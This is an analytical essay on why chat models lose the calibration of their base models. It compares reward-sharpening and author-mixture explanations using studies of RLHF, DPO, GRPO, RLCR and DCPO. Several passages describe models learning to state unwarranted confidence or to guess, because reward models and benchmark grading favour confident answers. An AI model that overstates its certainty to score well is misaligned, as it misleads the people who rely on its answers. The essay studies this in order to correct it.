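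If this account is right, a single temperature should restore most of the lost calibration. Kadavath and colleagues did find that T = 2.5 largely restored the calibration of their RLHF model. In this example, sharpening by a factor of 2.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.33. That figure is only illustrative, because the reward in their training was not simply a point for each correct letter.

The account also predicts that discrimination survives. On two-option questions, if one answer had a higher probability than another before training, it still does afterwards, so the AUROC stays exactly the same. In principle, one could invert the formula to recover the original 0.7, but this gets harder in practice as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, answers that are right 80% and 90% of the time both have probabilities above 0.999, and small irregularities in training could easily obscure the difference.

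### Why a developer would want this

If a chat model samples its answers from calibrated probabilities, it says A on 70% of the questions and B on the other 30%. It is then right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always says A, it is right 70% of the time. More generally, a model that says A with probability q has an expected accuracy of

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

This is linear in q and highest at q = 1. Log loss on the same questions is lowest at q = 0.7. The model has the same information about the questions in both cases, and only the scoring differs.

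A developer could get the 70% from the base model too, by always taking its top answer. But reward training scores answers that the model samples, so any probability left on B lowers the expected reward. Only the KL penalty keeps some probability there.

### The probability of saying yes

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, gave an early version of this argument in 2023, in an online discussion of OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting, had been puzzled that post-training seemed to make GPT-4 a much worse forecaster, and he credits Christiano's comments with helping clear this up.

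Christiano gives the example of a model that assigns 80% probability to answer A and 20% to B. A user wants this model to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than B in one conversation out of five. With a suitable prompt, a base model's output gives its probabilities for the answer, or at least for the answer that would appear on the internet. An RLHF model's output is a distribution over possible responses, and training has optimised it for high ratings, so one should expect it to put all its probability on the best response.

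Christiano argues that for most agents, the probability of saying yes differs from the probability that yes is true. A person who is 80% sure that a shop is open doesn't tell one in five people that it's closed. Base models are unusual because in them the two probabilities roughly coincide.

Others in the discussion suspected something worse, such as that RLHF had taught GPT-4 to exaggerate its confidence to please raters. Christiano thought they had misread the charts, which show token probabilities, not the model's answers when asked how sure it is. Laird illustrates the distinction with a model asked for a forecast. The model might give the output "90%" a probability of 80%. Its forecast is then 90%, and the 80% is only the probability that it outputs that forecast.

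Christiano also guessed that models would do much worse when stating a probability than when researchers read it from the base model's tokens, and that base and chat models would probably be about equally good at stating one. The results from the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested support the first guess but not the second, since the chat models' stated percentages were much worse calibrated than the base models'. Optimising the choice of answer can't by itself explain this difference, because a percentage is supposed to be an estimate. Either the training also rewarded confident percentages, or the difference has another cause.

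### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) develops the same idea into a general framework that distinguishes two tasks. In distribution estimation, a model tries to match the distribution that produced its data. In response prediction, it returns a single output and is scored on that output. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a good estimator gives heads a probability of 0.6, while a good predictor says heads every time, so its output distribution gives heads a probability of 1.

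The two tasks can look almost the same. Wagner and Abend give the example of the sentence opening "The keys to the cabinet". If a model is continuing the text, the probability it gives "are" should reflect how often "are" follows those words in text. If the model is asked which word is most likely to follow, "are" should get a probability close to 1 as long as it is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend think we should expect a gap between these two probabilities, which some earlier research treated as a defect in the model.

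They apply the same reasoning to confidence. Two models might give the same date of birth for an obscure person, one flatly and the other with "I think" and "not sure". If that date is their best guess, both should produce it nearly every time. The difference in confidence should appear in the wording, not in the probability of the date. Reward training pushes in this direction because developers define rewards for single outputs, not for distributions. On this view, calling chat models' overconfidence a calibration failure is "a category error", since their output probabilities were never meant to match their accuracy.

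This fits chat models well, but Wagner and Abend extend it to models trained only on text. They argue that a question in the prompt can be enough to turn the task into prediction if the text the model imitates consists of people's best guesses. They also say that a group of studies, including Kadavath and colleagues', generally found poor calibration. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on exam questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues found the same on open ones.

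Their framework contains a likely answer to this. Wagner and Abend also consider a writer who has seen the outcome of an event and reports it faithfully, in which case the probabilities of the words do match those of the event. Answer keys are mostly like this, since the people who write them usually know the answers. The model often doesn't, so to predict the key it has to spread its probability over the options according to how likely each is to be correct. A base model is therefore calibrated on exam questions in large part because most people who write down answers to such questions know them.

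Wagner and Abend recommend asking models to report probabilities explicitly, which they call second-order prediction. If the task is to report the chance of heads, "60%" is the accurate response, and estimating and choosing no longer conflict. They accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated today, but attribute this to shortcomings in the models' knowledge or reasoning, which further training could improve.

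The category-error argument gives a good reason not to treat the chat model's token probabilities as its credence, but it doesn't show that the model has a credence anywhere else. To choose the best answer, a model only has to rank the options, and a reward for being right does nothing to preserve its estimate of how much likelier one option is than another. That estimate could survive inside the network or gradually be lost.

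### Whether a better reward would keep the two together

One participant in the 2023 discussion objected that the probability of a model saying yes should match the probability that yes is true. If the model may only answer yes or no to a factual question, then truth alone should determine which answer is best. On this view, if the two probabilities differ, the reward is badly designed.

This is partly right. If training scored the model's whole answer distribution with a proper rule, the best distribution would be the calibrated one. But a reward that depends only on truth isn't enough. The reward in the worked example is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training on it still raises 0.7 to 0.945 or 0.992. Calibration depends on how the score varies with the probability the model assigns. Under log loss, the penalty for a wrong answer grows as the probability the model gave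 the right answer shrinks. A standard reward model can't apply such a penalty because it scores only the text of an answer, which is the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99.

One way around this is to have the model write its confidence next to its answer and to score that number with a proper scoring rule. This would encourage calibrated statements, but the probability the model assigns to the answer itself could still go to 1. Christiano doubted that ordinary RLHF encourages even calibrated statements, because a learned reward function is unlikely to make good quantitative trade-offs between different degrees of expressed uncertainty.

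### The uneven curve

Another objection in the discussion was about the shape of OpenAI's chart. After post-training, GPT-4 was much better calibrated for answers with probabilities of 10–40% than for those at 60–90%. If the model simply puts its probability on the best response, it isn't obvious why calibration should suffer so much more in the higher range.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #4: Introducing GPT-4*, suggested that RLHF might be passing on human miscalibration, and predicted that other human biases would grow as well. People tend to think in rough categories such as "highly unlikely", "plausible", "50/50" and "probably", and the calibration curve seemed to level off at around 35% in a similar way. But Mowshowitz expected a GPT-4 trader in prediction markets to pay too much for unlikely events and sell likely ones too cheaply. That underconfidence is a problem for the comparison,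 because chat models are usually overconfident.

The reward formula gives a simpler explanation, because OpenAI's chart counts all four answer letters. Suppose a calibrated base model gives the options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each option's average reward equals its chance of being right. With β = 0.2, the probabilities become 0.59, 0.27, 0.11 and 0.03. The top letter is now 0.19 too high, and the other three are too low by 0.03, 0.09 and 0.07. Because the probabilities still sum to 1, the top letter's error is as large as the other three combined. Letters with probabilities of 60–90% are always the model's top choice, and most of those at 10–40% are not, so calibration should look worse in the higher range.

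The formula can also produce a plateau in the calibration curve. If the base model gives the four answers to another question probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, training turns these into 0.66, 0.32, 0.01 and 0.01. The letter at 0.32 here and the letter at 0.59 in the previous example are then both right 40% of the time. Two invented questions can't establish that this happened to GPT-4, but they show that a lopsided curve isn't evidence against the objective reading.

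### What the reading leaves unexplained

A larger β, or training that stops sooner, would leave a chat model closer to calibration, which could be why Llama 3.1 lost much less calibration than Gemma 3. But almost any degree of overconfidence fits some value of β, so a stricter test would be to estimate β from a model's answers in one range of confidence and see whether it predicts the errors in the others. The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. It also assumes that rewards depend only on whether the answer is right, while real rewards also depend on tone, length and helpfulness.

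The rise in accuracy also needs a separate explanation. In the worked examples, accuracy stays the same because the top answer never changes, but in the six current pairs it rose by about 5 percentage points on average. Better handling of the question format could explain some of this rise, and training on correct answers could explain some of the rest.

The fine-tuning experiment by He and colleagues is the hardest result to explain on this reading. The reading does explain why training on the opening parenthesis alone did no harm, since that training favoured no answer over another. But training on the letters, with ordinary log loss and no reward, made the model overconfident on MMLU. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a proper loss favours calibration only on questions like those in the training data, which here were pairs of Quora questions. It does mean that a model can become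 overconfident without any training for reward.

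## Which stage of training does the damage, and whether other rewards avoid it

If the objective reading is right, supervised fine-tuning should mostly preserve calibration, because it uses the same log loss as text prediction. Preference fine-tuning and other reinforcement learning should cause most of the loss in calibration, since they reward the model for choosing a good answer. Several research groups have measured calibration stage by stage, and their results only partly fit this prediction.

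### Evidence that reward training does the damage

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions trained from it, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The measure of confidence was again agreement in meaning between sampled answers, so a change of wording alone couldn't have produced the gap. The DPO version started from the supervised one, so the difference between them must come from DPO and its training data, but this comparison covers only one family of models.

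Reinforcement learning on maths problems also raises confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the chat model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence on contest problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its ECE over five maths benchmarks still fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, so ECE can improve even when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

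Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, found the same rise in a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, whose confidence approached 100% in wrong solutions as well as right ones. They partly blame clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, because they think it lets probabilities drift upwards while preventing large decreases. But GRPO limits increases in much the same way, so clipping seems a weak explanation on its own. Their confidence measure also averages over every token of a worked solution, so it may reflect confidence in the wording more than in the answer.

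### Retraining an overconfident model

In a more controlled comparison, Xie, Liu and Yao (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026) trained separate copies of the chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, using the same 35,000 examples from seven benchmark tasks.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
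| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The experiment shows that log loss can largely correct an overconfident model on questions like those in the training data, while reward training on the same examples does not. It doesn't show that reward training damages a calibrated model, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and both reward methods lowered its ECE slightly.

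The results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, are more revealing than the averages. Each model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was correct, and the probability of "Yes" served as its confidence. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups, from the least to the most confident. The middle groups looked like this:

| Group | Confidence, supervised | Share right, supervised | Confidence, GRPO | Share right, GRPO |
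| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.23 | 15% | 0.00 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 23% | 0.00 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 44% | 0.01 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.64 | 64% | 0.96 | 67% |
| 7 | 0.78 | 81% | 1.00 | 79% |

The GRPO model's confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes one half. Its reward encouraged this. A correct judgement earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so the model did best by saying "Yes" whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong. In the starting model, the jump came much earlier, between groups with 24% and 34% right answers. GRPO kept the jump but moved it to about one half, and DPO had a similar effect. General overconfidence can't explain this, because the GRPO model has almost no confidence in answers that are right 30% of the time.

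Discrimination can also survive extreme overconfidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the starting model's average confidence rounds to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, but accuracy rises from 65% in the lowest of those nine to almost 100% in the highest. Tiny differences between probabilities just below 1 still carry a lot of information about whether an answer is correct, as the objective reading predicts.

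Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a similar contrast after training on only 500 examples per task. On the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, the ECE of Qwen3-8B was 0.168 before training, 0.060 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.148 after GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning kept its advantage on related tests the models hadn't trained on. Yaldiz and colleagues call the starting model a base model, but it was already very overconfident and could reason step by step, so it had probably been through post-training.

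Their comparison is also flawed because only the GRPO models reasoned before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues showed how much this matters by replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The high ECE after GRPO may therefore be due as much to the reasoning as to the reward.

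### Supervised fine-tuning can do damage too

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested Olmo 2, an open model family whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. They measured the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA in several ways:

| How confidence was measured | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
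| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Agreement in meaning between samples | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

Every stage of training worsens calibration as measured by token probability. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, seems to add far more error than the two reward stages. The evidence is that the base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.027 when it scored the final chat model's answers, though its error on its own answers could differ.

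However, the average probability of an answer's tokens is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. Suppose a model replies in a ten-token sentence, giving nine predictable tokens a probability of 0.99 and the token that names the answer a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.94, although the model has a 50% chance of naming something else. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model a standard way of phrasing its replies, so it could raise this average without making the model more confident in the facts. The measure is also unreliable for base models. On three other sets of open questions, the base model's scores for the chat model's answers had ECEs between 0.16 and 0.23.

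In the other two rows of the table, calibration instead improves after each reward stage. Agreement between samples is the measure closest to the one used for Mistral, where DPO did the harm. Rising accuracy may explain some of the improvement in Olmo 2, but these results don't support the idea that reward training, rather than supervised fine-tuning, does all the damage.

Supervised fine-tuning also harmed calibration in a study by He and colleagues, which used answer letters and so avoided the problem of wording. They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models at successive stages of post-training, and every stage raised confidence on MMLU, whether or not accuracy also rose. This agrees with their Quora experiment, where plain log loss was enough to cause overconfidence, and with Zhu and colleagues' finding that RLHF added little to the harm from supervised fine-tuning.

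### How log loss can make a model overconfident

He et al. suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes overconfidence because its data give each question one answer, with no sign of doubt. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary text also has only one next token at each point, and base models still learn to spread their probability over several tokens because they often can't predict which will come. Log loss makes a model certain only if it can nearly always predict the target.

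Fine-tuning could cause this in at least three ways. The first is through narrow or easy data. If a model gets 95% of its fine-tuning questions right, log loss rewards it for being about 95% confident. It may then be just as confident on exam questions that it gets right only half the time. This could explain the Quora result, where the model was fine-tuned on one simple task and then tested on MMLU.

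Repetition could have a similar effect. Once a model has memorised the fine-tuning answers, its accuracy on them is 100%, so more confidence in them always lowers the log loss. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the harm grew with repeated passes over the data. The same problem can arise on a single pass if the model learned the facts in pretraining. Tan and colleagues cite *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which attributes overconfidence to this kind of overlap.

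The model may also learn a confident manner from the people who write the training examples. These writers can look up the facts and then state them without hedging. A model trained on their answers learns to write without hedging even when it doesn't know the facts. This explanation applies best to long answers, and less well to the Quora experiment, where the training answers were single letters and had no tone to copy.

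The first two explanations could reconcile the conflicting results. Xie et al. and Yaldiz et al. fine-tuned their models on benchmark questions that the models often got wrong, then tested them on the same or similar tasks. The models therefore had many errors to learn from under log loss. The instruction data used for the Llama models had little in common with MMLU, so low loss on that data did not guarantee calibration on exam questions. Nobody has yet tested this by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on questions it already answers correctly and another on questions it often gets wrong, keeping the format and amount of data the same.

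This weakens the objective reading but doesn't refute it, because the theory predicts calibration only on familiar kinds of question. We can't use the theory to predict how much a particular set of examples will harm calibration.

### Confident wording, split preferences and guessing

Reward training can do further damage if the rewards favour confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng and colleagues found that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. Even a small bias can have a large effect. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty of weight β, a bonus b for confident wording multiplies the odds of that wording by exp(b/β). If a model uses confident wording on a quarter of the questions it is unsure about, a bonus of 0.3 with β = 0.1 raises that share to 87%.

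This could explain why chat models also state badly calibrated percentages, which rewarding the best choice of answer can't explain by itself. But it applies less directly to bare answer letters, since a letter like B can't be worded confidently or hesitantly.

Preference collapse is a better candidate there. The term describes a model that nearly always produces the majority's favourite answer even when people's preferences are split. Xiao and colleagues argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions and makes models overconfident. The DPO loss shows how it can arise. As Xie and colleagues point out, DPO does use a kind of log loss, but it applies the loss to the probability that one answer beats another:

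loss = −ln σ(β × ln(r(preferred) / r(rejected)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and r(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y divided by the starting model's. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons between them. The loss is lowest when σ(...) equals 0.6, which means that

r(A) / r(B) = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used, the ratio is about 3,300. A model that started with equal probabilities for A and B would end up writing A more than 99.9% of the time rather than 60%, even though it would be perfectly calibrated about which answer people prefer. Training usually stops well before the ratio gets this high. If A wins every comparison, the ratio can grow without limit.

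Xiao and colleagues also ask whether calibration can be restored without losing accuracy. Further fine-tuning can do this in what they call the calibratable regime, but models enter a non-calibratable regime as fine-tuning pushes their accuracy higher. For models in the non-calibratable regime, they add a penalty on calibration error to the training loss. The two regimes suggest that the trade-off between accuracy and calibration depends on how far training has gone.

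Grading can favour confident answers even when it has no bias towards confident wording. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance does. Developers who train or select models for high scores will therefore get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering beats abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. This would encourage a model to abstain at the right times, but it wouldn't make the probabilities of its answers match their accuracy, because above the threshold a model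 still scores best by giving its top answer every time.

### Rewards that score the confidence itself

If overconfidence comes from what the reward scores, a different reward should avoid it. The best-known attempt is RLCR, which Damani and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model writes an answer and then a confidence c between 0 and 1. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the reward as

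R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². Suppose A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Saying A with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average. Saying A with a confidence of 1 earns 0.40, and saying B with a confidence of 0.3 earns only 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and stating an honest confidence.

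However, the model also does best by giving A every time, so RLCR corrects its stated confidence but not the original problem with its answer probabilities.

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the ECE of stated confidence on the five maths benchmarks was 0.139 under RLCR, compared with 0.372 under ordinary GRPO. RLCR also improved discrimination. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.609 before training, fell almost to chance (0.532) under GRPO and rose to 0.753 under RLCR. Training that rewards only accuracy can therefore damage discrimination, at least in stated confidence. GRPO reduced the AUROC of token probabilities less, from 0.796 to 0.749.

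Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR sacrifices accuracy for this improvement, because training an overconfident model to be more accurate conflicts with training it to be less confident. Their derivation omits that higher accuracy itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The maths results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Among models that had to state a confidence, RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy and GRPO 57.4%, but RLCR was ahead on three of the five benchmarks and behind only on the two AIME contests, which have 30 problems each. The loss was clearer on code, where RLCR solved 26.7% of one set of problems and GRPO solved 32.0%. Wang and colleagues, however, found that RLCR was slightly more accurate on maths than a model trained for accuracy alone.

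Ma and colleagues developed DCPO to avoid the conflict by rewarding parts of the output separately. DCPO rewards the reasoning and answer tokens when the answer is right. It rewards the confidence tokens for how close the stated confidence is to a target, which combines the correctness of this answer with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. On the maths benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128.

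The confidence reward in DCPO is not a proper scoring rule, because it penalises the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. If a model gets a question right in 70% of its attempts, and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its attempts are right minimises the average distance by always stating 0.85. With a squared penalty, the best choice would be 0.7. DCPO's good results show that this flaw needn't be serious in practice, perhaps because the model can partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

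Wang and colleagues raise a more general objection to both methods. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model states during training. They sampled answers from three models before such training and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. The expected update to each value is proportional to how often the model states it, so a value the model almost never states hardly gains probability, even if it would earn the highest reward. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still clustered its confidences at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

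The improvement also transfers poorly. For models trained on maths, Wang and colleagues report these ECEs of stated confidence, averaged over eight maths benchmarks and eight of other kinds:

| Training | Maths | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original chat model | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 |
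| Supervised stage, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| Supervised stage, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 |

The proposed remedy is a supervised stage that trains the model with log loss to state a wide range of confidences, each matched to how often the model succeeds on that question. Without any reinforcement learning, this stage lowered the ECE on maths to 0.142, about as low as RLCR did. It reduced discrimination on the other subjects, but the later reinforcement learning restored it.

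Changing the scoring also affects token probabilities. Yaldiz and colleagues kept GRPO for the reasoning but trained the answer token with log loss. The target was full probability on the model's answer if it was right, and an equal split between all the options if it was wrong. This lowered ECE relative to ordinary GRPO for all three model sizes on all four tests, with little change in accuracy. Minimizing this loss still produces some overconfidence. If the model's answer to a two-option question is right 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when that answer has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9.

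Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a model overconfident. Its effect depends heavily on whether the reward scores the answer or the confidence. This supports the objective reading, but it doesn't prove that the usual rewards caused the overconfidence, because training a model to state accurate confidences would also correct overconfidence learned from confidently written examples.

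## The second reading: the base model blends many authors and the chat model speaks as one

Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration even though it uses the same log loss as text prediction, which is hard for the objective reading to explain. The mixture reading can explain this without appealing to rewards. A base model is trained to continue text by all kinds of people, and a prompt doesn't show exactly who is answering a question, so the model's probabilities blend the answers that different authors would give. In chat training the answers always come from one character, the assistant, and the blend narrows to what that character would say.

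### The blend and the single speaker

As a formula, the blend is

p(answer | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(answer | author, text)

The sum runs over everyone who might have written the text. The first factor is an author's weight, and the second is the chance that this author would give this answer. "Author" is meant loosely. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but integrates over a speaker's possible states, including emotions, beliefs and goals.

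Suppose any of 100 equally likely authors might be answering a question, and each is sure of their answer. Seventy would write A and thirty would write B, so the base model gives A a probability of 0.7. Chat training then makes the model speak as one of the seventy, so the probability of A rises to 1. On this reading, the 0.7 measured disagreement among the authors, which disappears when the model speaks as only one of them.

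There is some evidence that text prediction teaches a network to infer authors. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) invented an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels, and about a third of the articles it generated fitted each type. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

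The weight the network gives each type of author changes as a text goes on. Suppose the A and B sets are equally large and don't overlap, so that an O-type author draws on each set half the time. At the start of an article, the next proposition comes from the A set with probability 0.5. After one A proposition, the author can't be B-type, and the probability that the next proposition also comes from A is 0.83. After four in a row, it is 0.97. The network becomes much more confident only because it has more evidence about who is writing.

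Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, also describe a base model in dialogue as holding a distribution over characters, which narrows as the conversation proceeds. Their analogy is a game of 20 questions in which the model "thinks of" an object, answers the user's yes-or-no questions and finally names the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one.

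*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) extends the picture to post-training. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, and each post-training example raises the weight of the personas that would have given that reply. Marks and colleagues stress that the result is still a distribution, so the mixture reading has to go further than they do if it needs exactly one speaker. Kang and colleagues come closer to this, arguing that developers design post-training data to create a single "voice" whose personality hardly depends on the context.

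This reading seems to explain the Quora experiment by He and colleagues well, though it needs more assumptions than it first appears to. The letters made the model overconfident, and they carry information about who is answering because they come from someone who reliably recognises duplicate questions. The opening parenthesis carries no such information, and it did no harm.

### Majorities and the truth

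In the example with 100 authors, 0.7 is well calibrated only if majorities of 70% are right 70% of the time, and there is no general reason to expect that.

If people make their mistakes independently, majorities are right far more often than that. Suppose two options are equally likely beforehand and each author picks the right one with probability 0.51. When 70 out of 100 choose A, the odds that A is right are (0.51/0.49)^40, or about 5 to 1, so the blend should give A a probability of 0.83. If each author is right with probability 0.6, the odds are about 11 million to 1, and a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 is extremely underconfident.

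People don't make their mistakes independently, and popular misconceptions have the opposite effect. If 70% of authors share a false belief, the model gives it a probability of 0.7, and on a test of such questions its top answer is always wrong. Wagner and Abend give the example of a survey in which about 10% of American adults thought the Earth was flat. A model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't give that answer a probability of 10%. Text also misrepresents what people believe, because writers leave out what is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

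Authors can also agree on an answer that is out of date. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it names France, as almost any writer in its training data would have done.

A blend of opinionated people would be calibrated on exam questions only if these errors cancelled out at every level of confidence. It's hard to believe this happened for GPT-4's base model, which is almost perfectly calibrated. The earlier explanation, that people who write down answers to exam questions mostly know them, is more plausible.

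### Disagreement and ignorance

Now suppose the model treats the text as an exam with an answer key that is always right, so there is only one author, with a weight of 1. The model has only half learned the relevant fact. On questions where it has similar evidence, the key gives A 70% of the time, so the model minimises its expected log loss by giving A a probability of 0.7. The answer distribution is the same as with the 100 authors, but the spread now comes entirely from the model's ignorance rather than from disagreement among authors.

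The mixture formula fits both cases because one can write any answer distribution as a blend of authors who are each sure of their answer. For example, "a key with A" and "a key with B" could count as two authors, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The formula therefore predicts nothing without an independent claim about who the authors are, and calibration on multiple-choice questions can't supply one.

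Asking several questions in the same text could help distinguish a blend of authors from uncertainty about the correct answer. Suppose the model blends 100 authors from two rival schools, 70 from one and 30 from the other, and the schools disagree about two questions. Once the text gives the minority's answer to the first question, only the 30 could have written it, so the probability of the minority's answer to the second rises from 0.3 to 1. If the model is instead unsure about two unrelated entries in a correct answer key, seeing the first should leave the probability of the less likely answer to the second at 0.3. Solved examples in a prompt could also narrow the set of possible authors, but they teach the model the answer format too, so existing comparisons with and without examples don't isolate this effect.

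Where a credence could lie depends on the source of the spread. If the spread comes from disagreement, the 0.7 is nobody's degree of belief. Andreas argues that a model trained on people with incompatible beliefs needn't encode any belief of its own about a proposition, because the beliefs belong only to the individual authors it models. If the spread comes from a half-known key, the 0.7 reflects what the model has learned about the subject, so it is at least a better candidate for a credence.

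### What happens when the speaker is an expert

Chat training presumably favours a knowledgeable speaker rather than picking one at random. Experts are often sure of their answers, but a model that imitates an expert need not be, because it has to predict what the expert will say without all the information the expert has.

Imagine that half the possible authors know the answer to a four-option question and the other half guess at random. The model's evidence makes A correct with probability 0.7. The blend then gives A a probability of

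0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475

A is right 70% of the time, so the blend is underconfident. If training removes the guessers and leaves only the expert, the model's probability for A rises to 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated.

Marks and colleagues make a related distinction between a character and its author. If someone in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. A novelist who knows no chemistry can't write a chemist who is reliably right. Likewise, a model that lacks a fact can't reliably supply it to an assistant character who is supposed to know it. To minimize log loss, such a model would spread its probability over the things the assistant might say.

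Collapse follows if the speaker also has no information beyond the model's and always gives a best guess. The model can then predict exactly what the speaker will say. If the evidence gives A a 0.7 chance of being correct, the speaker says A, and the model assigns A a probability of 1 even though A is wrong in 30% of such cases. If the speaker knew the answer, or said A in only 70% of such cases, the probability would stay at 0.7.

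Wagner and Abend include a similar condition in their version of the formula, which sums over the rules a speaker might use to turn a belief into an answer. For a speaker who hasn't seen the outcome, they say the probability of the words matches that of the event if two conditions hold. The speaker's estimate must be correct, and the speaker must give each answer as often as the estimate implies. A speaker who wants to be right as often as possible breaks the second condition. The mixture reading is then nearly the same as the objective reading, because in both the token probabilities record a choice. They differ only in whether the model was rewarded for choosing or learned to predict someone who chooses.

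Whether chat training gives the model a single speaker who knows only what the model has learned depends on where the training answers come from. The people who write demonstrations often know more than that, so a model trained to predict them should still spread its probability over several answers. In reinforcement learning the model generates the answers itself, so the speaker has no extra knowledge, and the reward favours the model's best guesses. The mixture reading therefore also predicts that reinforcement learning causes most of the loss of calibration. The exception is supervised fine-tuning on questions the model can already answer, which should also harm calibration because the training answers match the model's own best guesses.

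The Quora result could be such an exception. If the model could already identify most duplicates, the letters it was trained on would usually have matched its top answer, and it might have learned to put high probability on its top answer on MMLU too. But the earlier explanation, that confidence learned on an easy task carries over to harder ones, fits the result just as well and doesn't involve authors.

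### Reward training as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) seems to give the mixture reading a mathematical basis. The paper first shows that without a KL penalty, all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers can then no longer use the model's probabilities to measure its uncertainty.

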